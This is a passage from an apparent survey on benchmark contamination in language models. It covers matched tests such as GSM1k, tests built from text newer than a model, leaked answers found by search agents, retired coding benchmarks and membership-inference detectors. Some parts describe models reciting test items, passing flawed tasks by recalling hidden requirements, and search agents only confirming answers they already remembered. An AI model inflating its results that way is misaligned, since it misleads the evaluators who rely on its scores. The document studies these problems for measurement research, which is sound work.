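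Most other large gaps were less stable. With the standard prompt, 17 models had a positive gap of at least 1.96 standard errors, compared with the one or two expected by chance. With the alternative prompt, 12 did, and only five models had such a gap with both. Switching from the standard prompt to the alternative raised DeepSeekMath 7B's GSM8K score from 18.7% to 76.0% and changed its gap from −3.1 points to 6.4. The scoring software marks a correct answer as wrong if its format does not match the examples, so a score can reflect both a model's arithmetic and how well it follows the format.

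The GSM1k results also changed between versions of the study. The first version described 1,250 problems and reported drops of up to 13%, with one Phi-3 model doing almost 10% worse on the new test. In the latest version, the largest drop is 8 points, and no Phi-3 model has a gap above 4.4 points.

#### Recall of the original test

If memorisation caused the gaps, models that had memorised more of GSM8K should have larger ones. For each model, the team calculated how probable it found the text of the GSM8K test:

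(1/c) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability the model gives each token after the ones before it, and c is the number of characters. Dividing by characters makes models with different tokens comparable. The correlation between models' ranks on this measure and their ranks by gap was 0.36 (p = 0.03), a modest link. The first version gave a squared correlation of 0.32, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.57, so the evidence for memorisation is weaker than it first appeared.

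The link between the probability a model assigns to the test text and the size of its gap is weak. Two versions of Mixtral-8x22B assigned the lowest and highest probabilities but had similar gaps. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but assigned the text a relatively low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training on worked solutions revealed the reasoning for GSM8K problems without including the problems themselves. The Llemma models had minimal gaps, although they assigned the text a high probability and their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. The team concludes that contamination is probably only part of the explanation for the gaps.

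The leading models of the time had almost no gap. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their developers may have filtered the data better, or that the models may be good enough to solve new problems whether or not they have seen the old ones. They favour the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap and its developer is unlikely to have protected only that model from leaks. Scores near the top of the scale also have less room for inflation. A model that would score 93% without a leak can gain at most 7 points, even if it memorises every answer. A gap near zero is therefore weak evidence that a strong model's training data was clean.

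### Retro-holdouts

Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, set out stricter checks for a matched test. A holdout is a part of a dataset that researchers keep back from the start. Few benchmarks have one, so the team proposed writing one afterwards, which they call a retro-holdout. They accept it only if four statistical tests all fail to find a difference from the original:

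- Older models, from before the benchmark's release, score about the same on both sets.
- A BERT model fine-tuned to tell the sets apart does no better than chance.
- The questions within the new set are about as similar in meaning to each other as those in the old one.
- People cannot pick out the new item from a group of three.

They applied this to TruthfulQA, a 2021 benchmark that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, but could match only part of it. Its creators had written many questions and discarded those that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly, so the remaining questions were unusually hard for that model. Copying this selection would have required the same version, which is no longer available. The team therefore used only unfiltered questions about misconceptions.

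The new set, Retro-Misconceptions, passed all four tests. BERT identified the source of 53.7% of items (chance is 50%), and people picked out the new item 31.3% of the time (chance is 33.3%). Some of the 20 models tested scored as much as 16 points higher on the public questions than on the new ones. The gaps were 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B.

These results differ from those for GSM1k, where GPT models had no gap. A model can work out the answer to a new arithmetic problem but not whether a particular popular belief is false, so memorising the old questions may help more with misconceptions. The new misconceptions may also be less well known than the old ones, and a recent model might know more about famous misconceptions without having seen TruthfulQA.

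The four tests do not fully rule this out. For two of the three older models, the score difference between the sets had an uncertainty of 7 to 8 points, so the comparison could miss a sizeable difference in difficulty. Differences are also harder to detect with a small set. GSM1k had only 50 public problems at the time, but Haimes and colleagues could still distinguish them from GSM8K on two of the tests, the one based on BERT and the one based on similarity of meaning.

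A matched test also becomes unreliable once models may have trained on it. Haimes and colleagues endorse Retro-Misconceptions only for models whose training data ends before 2024, because they put parts of it on the web in January 2024. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private but had to send it to companies that ran their models on their own servers. They held back some finished problems that no model had received. If GSM1k leaked, later models should do better on it than on the held-back problems.

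### Gaps in newer models

Later work on grade-school mathematics found small gaps. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) changed the numbers in GSM8K problems and counted logical errors separately from arithmetic ones. The rate of logical errors rose by 6 percentage points for Gemma 2 2B and 4 for Mistral 7B, but only about 1 for GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 7B. It fell by 2 points for Llama 3.2 3B and one Phi-3 model. The Phi result shows that a gap on one new version of a test may not appear on another.

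*Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used GSM1k to investigate why SDAR-Chat, a family of general chat models, sometimes beat specialised reasoning models on GSM8K. The SDAR-Chat models scored 2 to 7 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. One with 4 billion parameters scored 86.1% on GSM8K and 82.6% on GSM1k, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors. The paper assumes that GSM1k cannot be in existing training data, which is becoming less safe to assume because Zhang and colleagues promised to publish the whole test by the end of 2025.

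Gaps are much larger for difficult programming tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeats a comparison designed by Lo and Lo, who changed the requirements or the starting code of 89 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and updated the reference solutions and tests to match. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the modified ones, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro scored 83.8% and 68.0%. Each model tried the original tasks four times and the modified ones twice. The gaps are 3.1 and 3.9 standard errors if every attempt counts as independent, but only 1.9 and 2.5 if repeated attempts at a task always have the same outcome.

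However, the modified tasks may be harder. An unusual extra requirement, such as using only lowercase letters in filenames, gives a model another way to fail even if it has never seen the original. Testing a capable model that could not have trained on DeepSWE would show how much of the drop comes from the changes.

Safarzadeh and colleagues tested six newer models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and Llama 3.1 405B, on reworded text-to-SQL questions from Spider and three other benchmarks. GPT-5 wrote ten paraphrases of each question, and the team ranked them by how much their grammar differed from the original. Every model lost more than 10 to 15 points on the most distant Spider paraphrases, while accuracy hardly changed on BIRD, a benchmark from 2023.

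Safarzadeh and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that models had memorised Spider, the older test. A general weakness with unusual grammar should have affected BIRD too. However, BIRD differs from Spider in more than age. People also judged only a little over 85% of a sample of the Spider paraphrases to mean the same as the originals, so some of the lost accuracy may come from faulty paraphrases.

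#### A current model that can recite the test

A leaked test does not always produce a large gap, even in a model that has clearly memorised it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave base models, which are pretrained but not further trained as assistants, a few solved examples and one test question, and let them continue writing after their answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other test items that were not in the prompt. Over many runs, it reproduced 80.1% of the GSM8K test word for word, with the answers. The figure was 5.1% for Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base and 0.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

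In a normal run, ERNIE scored 91.2% on GSM8K. The study also reports a score of 17.2%, calculated by marking every item the model could reproduce as wrong. This greatly underestimates ability, because a model may also be able to solve problems it has memorised. The two scores allow a better estimate. ERNIE answered about 92% of the reproduced items correctly and 86% of the rest. If the two groups are equally hard and the rest did not leak, the leak added about 5 points to the normal score. It may have added more, because the study counted only exact matches and ERNIE may have memorised other items less precisely. A run on new GSM8K-style problems would avoid this difficulty.

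### Other causes of a gap

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in testing language models, treats the GSM1k results as grounds for concern about exposure but not as proof that contamination caused the gaps. A harder new test, training aimed at the old test's style, or choosing models by their scores on the old test could also produce such gaps.

#### Unequal difficulty

Checks by people can miss differences that matter only to models. Models from before the old test's release are a better control, because any gap in their scores must come from difficulty or chance. Subtracting their gap from the suspect model's gap leaves a better estimate of the inflation:

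adjusted gap = (old − new, suspect model) − (old − new, control model).

A control model must be able to solve enough problems for its scores to show whether the two tests are equally hard. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-2, which solved less than 1% of the problems in either set, and GPT-NeoX-20B. Haimes and colleagues compare using a weak control to giving a young pupil two mathematics exams, one covering everything up to the end of high school and the other with university-level questions in place of the high-school ones. The pupil will score about the same on both, although the second is harder. To raise the scores of their own older models, Haimes and colleagues added worked examples and let the models give several answers.

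Pythia-12B is another possible control in the GSM1k results, because its training data, the Pile, ends before GSM8K's release. It scored 3.6% on GSM8K and 2.5% on GSM1k with the standard prompt, and 4.9% and 3.0% with the alternative. A model not exposed to GSM8K should have no gap, but the gap with the alternative prompt is 2.6 standard errors. This may be chance, given how many models the team tested, or GSM1k may have fewer very easy problems. A gap at such low scores is weak evidence of how the tests' difficulty compares for a model that solves 80% of the problems.

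New tests designed to contradict what a model has learned cannot measure inflation in this way. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LASTINGBENCH*, took tests in which a model answers questions about long documents and rewrote the key evidence, choosing for each item the version that conflicted most with what the model had learned. Scores fell by up to 30%, but part of the fall comes from the conflict. When the team changed the evidence at random instead, scores on one benchmark fell less. A model may also have learned a true fact from many sources, and so keep giving the original answer when the evidence is changed, without having seen the test.

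#### Training aimed at the old test

Developers can raise a score without using any test items by training on large numbers of similar questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls this "benchmaxxing" and uses "benchleaking" only for training on the test items themselves. If the new test closely matches the old one, training on their general format should raise both scores equally. A gap between the scores appears when the training material imitates features of the old test that the new one lacks, such as the types of problem most common in GSM8K.

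If a gap between old and new test scores disappears when the prompt contains different examples, as it did for many models on GSM1k, it is more likely to come from the format than from memorised answers. Stronger evidence of memorisation is output containing details that the model could not have inferred from similar questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated a test by Schaeffer and Räuker on Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which models carry out tasks on a computer and hidden tests check the results. In 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi-K3.1-Pro's output while working included what appeared to be hidden requirements, although these were in neither the instructions nor anything it had read during the task. The same happened in one task with the earlier Kimi-K3.

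This works only if the details are arbitrary. In one task, the model had to harmonise a tune in the style of Bach, and it listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests used. But music textbooks give typical ranges for soprano, alto, tenor and bass, so the model might have listed them without having seen the tests. An odd filename or an unusual numerical limit would be more convincing evidence of memorisation.

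#### Selection on the old test

Developers often save many versions of a model during training and release the one with the best benchmark scores. Part of that version's lead is luck with the particular test items, which does not carry over to new ones. This creates a gap between its scores on the old and new tests even if no version was trained on the old test.

For a model with a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error on GSM8K's 1,319 items is about 1.1 points. If a developer picks the best-scoring of 10 equally good versions, its score will be about 1.7 points too high on average, or about 2.8 points with 100 versions. The excess is usually smaller, because real versions of a model tend to get the same items right. Selection could therefore account for many of the 1- to 3-point gaps on GSM1k, but not for Math-Shepherd's 7-point gap or the 13-point gaps on TruthfulQA.

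Researchers can check for selection by testing the versions that the developer did not choose. If luck caused the gap, it should be smaller or absent in those versions, whereas a leak into their shared training data should affect them all.

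## Tests built from text newer than the model

Writing a matched test takes a lot of work, and the test loses its value once models may have trained on it. But contest organisers, scientists and journalists produce new material all the time, and a model cannot have trained on text that first appeared after its training ended. Nobody has to search the training data to confirm this, so it holds even when the developer keeps that data secret.

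The argument depends on when the text first appeared anywhere and when the developer last added data to the model. A benchmark's publication date can be much later than the text in it. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, but one of its tasks comes from work in 2022 on a new version of Django, a popular web framework. The model's cutoff date must cover all stages of training, not just pretraining. The gap between the two dates is widest for models trained only on old books, whose cutoff is decades before most modern text.

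A recent date also does not show that the ideas in a text are new. A teacher can write a question today whose answer has been in textbooks for a century.

### How dated tests work

In *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) collected programming problems from contests on the websites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. Thousands of people enter these contests, and unclear or faulty problems tend to be exposed as a result. The team recorded the date of each contest. To test a model, a researcher uses only problems released after its knowledge cutoff, or after the model's release if the developer has not published a cutoff. To compare two models, the researcher uses only problems released after the later of their two dates. The model writes a program for each problem, and the program must pass that problem's tests, of which there are 17 on average.

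The first year of contests, from May 2023 to May 2024, gave 511 problems, of which only 349 were from September 2023 or later. Fewer of these problems are usable for each newer model, so a dated test needs a steady supply of new ones.

*LiveBench* (2024) covers more subjects, including mathematics, data analysis and language. Its questions come from recent competitions, research papers and datasets, and software checks the answers against known correct ones. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of record scores, the maintainers replace about a sixth of the questions each month, so the whole test changes in about six months. If they remove the oldest questions first, a model whose training data ended three months ago could have seen about half of the current set.

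LiveBench's maintainers publish its questions, so each version can become training data for later models. Its subtitle now describes it as "contamination-limited", although some papers still cite it as "contamination-free". The questions also become harder over time by design, so a model's score on this month's version can't be compared with another model's score on a version from last year.

### Accuracy by release date

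When test items are dated, a researcher can also look for signs of contamination by plotting a model's accuracy against the month each item appeared. If exposure to items during training raised the score, accuracy should fall around the training cutoff.

Jain and colleagues found such drops on LeetCode problems. DeepSeek-Instruct, a programming model released in September 2023, did much worse on problems from that month onwards. GPT-4o's accuracy fell on problems from November 2023, its stated training cutoff, and Codestral, from the French company Mistral, did worse on problems from after January 2024. Jain and colleagues conclude that the older problems were probably in the training data.

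A run of unusually hard contests would lower every model's accuracy in the same months, but these models declined at different times, and at least two of the drops match dates specific to the model concerned.

The contest sites' own ratings also suggest that difficulty changed little overall. Subtracting the later problems from the full set gives the mix for each period:

| Problems released | Easy | Medium | Hard |
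|---|---|---|---|
| May to August 2023 | 57 (35%) | 70 (43%) | 35 (22%) |
| September 2023 to May 2024 | 125 (36%) | 136 (39%) | 88 (25%) |

A model that solves 80% of easy problems, 30% of medium ones and 5% of hard ones would score 42.2% on the earlier set and 41.6% on the later one, so the change in the mix of difficulties would lower its score by only 0.6 points. But these figures combine all three sites, while the drops were on LeetCode alone. The problems a site labels medium can also become harder or easier over time.

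A drop in a single month is weak evidence of memorisation, because the collection has only 235 LeetCode problems from 13 months, or about 18 a month. For a model that solves half the problems, the standard error for one month is almost 12 percentage points. Researchers therefore need to combine several months on each side of the cutoff.

A control model can help separate the effect of exposure from that of difficulty, as it does for matched tests. Suppose a suspect model scores 60% on problems published before its training cutoff and 40% on later ones. An older model, whose training ended before any of the problems appeared, scores 35% and 28% on the same two sets. Subtracting the older model's 7-point drop from the suspect's 20-point drop leaves 13 points that exposure might explain, if the difference in difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points.

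Even after adjustment, a drop in score on newer questions may not come from memorised answers. A question about a recent election or a new version of some software requires knowledge that an older model cannot have, so the model will do worse on it even if it memorised none of the earlier questions. Self-contained puzzles largely avoid this problem. Many tests of methods for detecting training data have a similar flaw, because they confuse when a text was written with whether the model was trained on it.

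A model may also have memorised test problems even if its accuracy doesn't drop suddenly at the training cutoff. People continue to post solutions for years after a contest, so the corpus may contain hundreds of copies of an older problem but only a few of one released just before the cutoff. Exposure could then produce a gradual decline in accuracy instead of a sudden drop. A very capable model may also do equally well on old and new problems, as the leading models did on GSM1k.

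Comparing scores on a test of dated problems with scores on an older test can also hint at memorisation. Jain and colleagues found that some models did well on both LiveCodeBench and HumanEval, an older set of programming exercises, while others did well only on HumanEval. The latter were mainly openly available models that developers had fine-tuned. These models may have been trained on HumanEval's items or on many similar exercises, and the comparison cannot show which.

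### Uncertain cutoffs

A developer usually states one cutoff for a model, but the model's sources may end at different times. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) estimate an "effective cutoff" for each source, without access to the training data, by testing a model on successive versions of the same material. If the model fits the March version of an encyclopaedia better than earlier or later ones, its effective cutoff for that encyclopaedia is around March. They found that effective cutoffs often differed greatly from the reported ones.

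Text written after a model's effective cutoff may still be in its training data, because the effective cutoff only shows which version of a text the model knows best. For example, a corpus might contain mostly old copies of a page and a few from a year later. A dated test therefore needs text newer than the latest document in the training data.

*LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates cutoffs by asking models about events from different dates. xAI's Grok-4 answered reliably about events from the start of 2021 to late 2024. On later events, its accuracy fell sharply and it refused more questions. The study puts its earliest likely cutoff at late 2024.

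Refusals are ambiguous evidence, however, because developers train models to decline questions about events after the declared cutoff. A model could therefore refuse even if it had learned from newer text. The fall in accuracy is ambiguous for the same reason if refusals count as poor answers.

Later training stages can also add material newer than the pretraining corpus. Developers may fine-tune a model on recent problems, conversations with users, or answers written by a newer model, and the stated cutoff may not reflect any of these. Using the model's release date is safer, because a fixed version cannot have trained on anything written after its release. For a hosted model, the researcher also needs to know that the company has not updated it since.

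A test that is too new to be in one model's training data can appear in the training data of its successor a few months later. Some problems from a 2024 mathematics competition were already in the January 2025 web crawl, and Anthropic found reworded problems from the 2025 competition in the training data of a model it released in November 2025.

### New items made from old ones

A recent test item can still depend on older text in the model's training data. LiveBench, for instance, includes questions from new sources as well as harder versions of tasks from older benchmarks. A model is less likely to be able to recall the exact answer to a harder version, but the original task may still be in its training data.

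Singh's experiment with deliberately leaked answers shows how much of the advantage from exposure can remain after tasks are rewritten. Besides paraphrasing the tasks, Singh changed the structure of their databases or programming interfaces, but kept the leaked fact that determined the correct answer. The average gain from exposure was 6.3 points on the original tasks and 4.1 on the restructured ones, so about two-thirds of it remained. One model's gain fell from 10.7 points to 5.6 on database tasks but hardly changed on Python tasks.

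These figures are a poor basis for correcting scores on real benchmarks. Singh put each leaked fact in the training data 64 times, 32 times in each of two formats, and designed the tasks so that a model could not work out the answer without that fact. A model can often solve ordinary benchmark problems by reasoning, and the adapted version of a problem may have a different answer.

### Answers found during the test

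A knowledge cutoff offers no protection if the model can search the web while taking the test. The item may be newer than the model's training data, but it is older than the search. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) studies this problem in agents that run many searches and read the pages they find. It distinguishes three levels:

- **Metadata:** the search results include an address that reveals the benchmark's name or a question's ID number, even before the agent opens the page.
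- **Question context:** the agent finds benchmark material that narrows down the possible answers.
- **Explicit answer:** the agent finds a page with both the question and its correct answer.

In the last case, the agent only has to copy the answer. A few such cases raise the score most on difficult tests. Suppose an agent finds the answers to 5% of the questions. The leak adds 4 points to its score if it would otherwise have answered 20% of those questions correctly, but only 1 point if it would have answered 80% correctly.

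Unlike training, a search leaves a record, so researchers can save every query and page and check them for benchmark names, questions and answers. Blocking known benchmark sites, as Anthropic did in two tests of Claude Opus 5, prevents some leaks but misses copies on other sites. It is safer to give the agent a fixed collection of pages saved before anyone published the test.

In a test of web search, an agent that remembers the answer can make a few searches to confirm it and appear to be good at research. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) asks in its subtitle whether search agents are searching or "just verifying what they already know". Questions about facts newer than the model's training data would prevent this, provided the model could not have predicted the answer.

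### Tests that developers retired

OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 partly because of contamination and faulty tests. The best scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. From the 500 problems, it selected 138 that an earlier model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82 problems.

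The two faults made each other worse. In one problem, the hidden tests required a function name, `get_annotation`, that the description never mentioned. A programmer could write a correct solution and still fail, while a model trained on the original fix could reproduce the name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If it solved all of them only because of exposure during training, that exposure added 6.2 percentage points to its score, but some of the solutions may have been lucky guesses.

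OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI's checks had also found some contamination in that benchmark, but much less, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, this time because of faulty tasks. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated review with human supervision found that 27.4% of the tasks were broken, and a separate review by engineers found that 34.1% were.

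These figures imply that the best model passed many broken tasks. If 27.4% were broken, only 72.6% were sound, so at least 7.7% of all tasks must have been both broken and passed. Some had tests so weak that incomplete solutions could pass, but the same review found that these made up only 4.1%, so the model must also have passed other broken tasks, such as those with overly strict tests or missing requirements. It may have guessed the missing details, inferred them from the surrounding code or remembered them. The pass rate alone is not enough to tell which, and OpenAI does not attribute the rise to contamination.

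Other developers have dropped individual scores without abandoning a benchmark for good, as Anthropic did with MMMU-Pro for Claude Mythos Preview.

### Proofs that nobody had written

A proof of an open mathematical problem is the most extreme case of unseen text, because no model, whatever its training cutoff, can have memorised a proof that nobody has written.

In November 2026, a startup announced that AI had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. It concerns polynomials whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose output is between 0 and 1. An input's influence measures how much changing it affects the output on average. The conjecture was that if the output varies enough, at least one input's influence must be above a minimum that depends on the polynomial's degree d but not on the number of inputs. The new proof gives a minimum of about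 1/d⁶.

Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains why the conjecture matters for quantum computing. If a quantum algorithm looks up bits of its input T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can look up the most influential bit, then the next, and continue until the rest hardly matter. Quantum computers therefore cannot answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer lookups than ordinary computers.

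PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the startup Physical Superintelligence found the proof with its own research system, which ran an Anthropic model that is not public. The company also wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Aaronson says human experts have gone through the proof and understood it.

Lean's check shows that the proof is correct, but not that its ideas are new. The evidence for novelty is the problem's history. Specialists had worked on it for years, and an attempted proof in 2019 turned out to be wrong. But they had also published the conjecture and proofs of many special cases, some of them very recent, and the model may have learned techniques from this work and combined them. The result therefore rules out recall of a finished proof, but it is unclear how much of the argument the model had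 already seen in pieces.

Proofs like this are also difficult to turn into a score. Developers announce the problems their models solve but seldom list all those they tried. Without that list, nobody can calculate a success rate to compare with a model's accuracy on an old benchmark. Aaronson, for example, was surprised that this conjecture was missing from a large set of results OpenAI had released a few weeks earlier, and assumed that the company had attempted it.

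### Unpublished work that a model may have seen

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that they can "blow up", giving a fluid infinite speed at some point. This solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents found the proof using an unreleased model, and that Lean has checked it. There is a dispute over whether other people's unpublished work helped.

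*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) summarises an account by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. He had worked on related problems for almost a year with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. They used both Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's programming tool Codex, and put all their drafts into Codex. They had a breakthrough on August 15. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard of their progress and then took up the same method. He says OpenAI told him its model had not looked up user data, but did not answer when he asked whether it had trained on their sessions.

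OpenAI denies using their work. By its account, staff heard rumours on September 1 that two Millennium problems had been solved, and set agents to work on all the open ones. The agents solved Navier–Stokes on September 5. In *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Howlett quotes the OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck as saying, "We did not use their prompt or models or proof." Bubeck also said OpenAI's model had solved a related problem, on the Euler equations, by a completely different method from theirs.

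The two sides agree that OpenAI began its effort after news of some kind had reached it, and the Navier–Stokes proof uses a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's. But the similarity is weak evidence that the model saw their drafts, because Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed the approach and both groups could have built on that earlier work.

OpenAI's statements about training changed during the first week. According to *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026), the company at first could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. By September 11, it was more definite. It told Australia's ABC that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the last two months could not have influenced the system, "including training", as quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) in a post on the social network Mathstodon.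 theHigherGeometer asks why the denial covers only two months. That period includes the August breakthrough but not most of the pair's year of work. Popular AI also notes that no evidence proves that the model trained on their private work.

Mathematicians were still divided a week later, when Live Science's *'Predatory behavior': Elite mathematicians clash over OpenAI's 'solution' to million-dollar math problem* reported from a conference in Heidelberg. OpenAI could help settle the question about training by publishing the date the model's training ended. If training ended before the pair wrote their first draft, the model cannot have learned from any of their drafts. If it ended later, someone would have to search the training data for the drafts and anything derived from them. Neither check would show whether hearing that others had succeeded helped OpenAI choose where to look.

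## Detecting training text from a model's probabilities

Outsiders cannot search OpenAI's training data for Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts, but they can use membership inference to look for evidence in the model. Training on a text makes a model better at predicting it, so a text that a model predicts unusually well may have been in its training data. To decide what counts as unusual, researchers need comparison texts that they know were not in the training data.

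### How a detector scores a text

The detector runs the text through the model and records the probability of each token, given the tokens before it. For a text x of T tokens, the average loss is

L(x) = −(1/T) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

A low loss means the model predicts the text well. The simplest detector classifies a text as training data if its loss is below a chosen threshold.

Loss has the same weakness as PreCog, because some text is easy to predict whether or not a model has seen it. One correction uses zlib, a common file-compression program that shrinks repetitive text more than varied text:

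zlib score = L(x) / (size of x in bytes after compression).

A repetitive text has a small compressed size, which raises its score and offsets its low loss.

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a method called Min-K% Prob that ignores the easy tokens. They reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few words that the model finds very improbable, while a text from the training data contains fewer of them. The score is the average log probability of the least probable k% of tokens:

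Min-K%(x) = (1/E) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where the sum covers only the E tokens in that group. In a small trial, k = 20 worked best. A score closer to zero suggests that the text is a member.

These methods can disagree. Suppose two texts have ten tokens each:

| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Eight of 0.5, two of 0.01 | Ten of 0.23 |
| Average loss | 1.48 | 1.47 |
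| Compressed size | 50 bytes | 40 bytes |
| zlib score | 0.030 | 0.037 |
| Min-20% | −4.61 | −1.47 |

The two losses are almost equal. The zlib score makes A look more like a member because A is harder to compress, while Min-20% makes B look more like one because B has no very improbable tokens.

Another way to account for text that is easy to predict is to subtract the loss of a second model, called a reference model, on the same text. If the reference model is similar to the first but has not seen the text, most of the difference should come from the first model having trained on it. Such a reference model rarely exists, because developers train on the same parts of the web.

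### Setting the threshold

To decide which scores count as high, a researcher runs the detector on known non-members and chooses a threshold that few of them pass. If 10 of 1,000 non-members pass, the false-alarm rate is 1%. The detection rate is the share of members that pass the same threshold.

Researchers compare detectors using the AUC (area under the curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. The AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

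To set a threshold for GPT-3, Shi and colleagues took 100 passages from each of 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorised and 50 books first published in 2023. Min-K% separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.88. They then applied the most accurate threshold to 100 copyrighted books from Books3, a collection in the Pile. In nearly 90% of these books, Min-K% classified more than half the passages as training data. Shi and colleagues call this strong evidence that GPT-3 was trained on copyrighted books from Books3.

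That conclusion requires the detector to reject older books that were not in GPT-3's training data. All the known non-members were new, so the threshold may separate older prose from newer prose instead. Testing the detector on older books known to be absent from the training data would have shown whether it does.

### Telling old text from new

Shi and colleagues also built WikiMIA, a benchmark for comparing detectors. Its members are 394 Wikipedia articles about events, created before 2017, and its non-members are 394 such articles created after the start of 2023. Many models released between those dates were trained on Wikipedia, so their training data probably included the older articles and could not have included the newer ones. Across five models, Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for loss.

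The dates guarantee that the non-members are absent from the training data, but they also make the non-members different from the members. An article about an event in 2023 mentions people and products that do not appear in an older model's training data, so the model assigns those words a low probability. A detector could therefore succeed by telling old text from new. This would be of little use to an auditor, who can already rule out articles written after the model's release by their dates.

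In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested how well such differences alone could identify members, using "blind" classifiers that look at the text but not the model. On WikiMIA, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, a rule based on the latest date in each text detected 52.3% of the members, and a classifier that used only word counts detected 94.7%. The best published detector, a variant of Min-K% called Min-K%++, detected 43.2%.

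The team found blind methods that did better on all eight datasets they examined.

| Dataset | Measure | Best published detector | Blind method |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Detection at 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA, from Shi and colleagues' book test | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers or one later month | Detection at 1% false alarms | 5.9% | 10.6% |
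| arXiv, one month or the next | Detection at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (images with captions) | Detection at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg books | Detection at 1% false alarms | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Three of the differences are very small, but the criticism holds even if the blind methods only match the detectors. If a classifier can do as well from the text alone, the detector's score is not evidence that the model retained anything.

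Even when datasets were carefully matched by date, they still contained clues to membership. One arXiv dataset compared papers from February and March 2023, and the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a filename connected with a conference deadline that month. In the Gutenberg dataset, all the books dated from 1850 to 1910, but volunteers had added the non-members to the website later. By then the site's standard preface had changed, for example by linking to files ending in ".html" instead of ".htm". Even when Das and colleagues ignored the formatting, the blind method detected 16.6% of the members.

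*SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), a survey by Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), found the same fault using another word-count classifier. The classifier's AUC was 0.99 on WikiMIA, 0.94 on BookMIA, 0.69 on a set of arXiv papers, and about 0.6 on two sets that used paper abstracts and questions from Stack Exchange. On the Gutenberg books, it fell from 0.997 to 0.89 when the team cut the first and last tenth of each book to remove the standard text. The remaining clues included old spellings such as "mediæval".

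Meeus and colleagues counted at least ten new detection methods whose developers tested them on datasets of this kind. Those methods may work, but readers cannot tell from the published scores which ones detect exposure.

### Splitting one collection at random

The creators of the Pile set aside a random part of it as a test set, so its training and test texts come from the same sources and dates. Duan, Suri and colleagues used this split in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) to test five detectors on Pythia, a family of models trained on the Pile. For the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, the detectors' AUCs on the Pile as a whole ranged from 0.51 to 0.56. Comparison with a reference model worked best. No detector exceeded 0.6 on any of the seven sources they tested separately, except code on GitHub.

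When Duan and colleagues kept the same Wikipedia members but took non-members from articles created from August 2023 onwards, the best AUC rose from 0.58 to 0.80. The model was also the same, so the improvement came from the choice of non-members.

Duan and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on the random split. The first is that pretraining leaves little trace of any single text, because the corpus is huge and the model is trained on most of it only about once. In support, they found that detection was generally easiest early in training, then became harder as the models were trained on more data. In another set of models, trained on the same data several times, detection improved with each repetition.

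Their second explanation is that members and non-members overlap. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word runs in the Wikipedia non-members also occurred in the training data, as did 76.9% of those in the GitHub non-members. A model that has seen most of a text's phrases elsewhere may predict it almost as well as a text it trained on.

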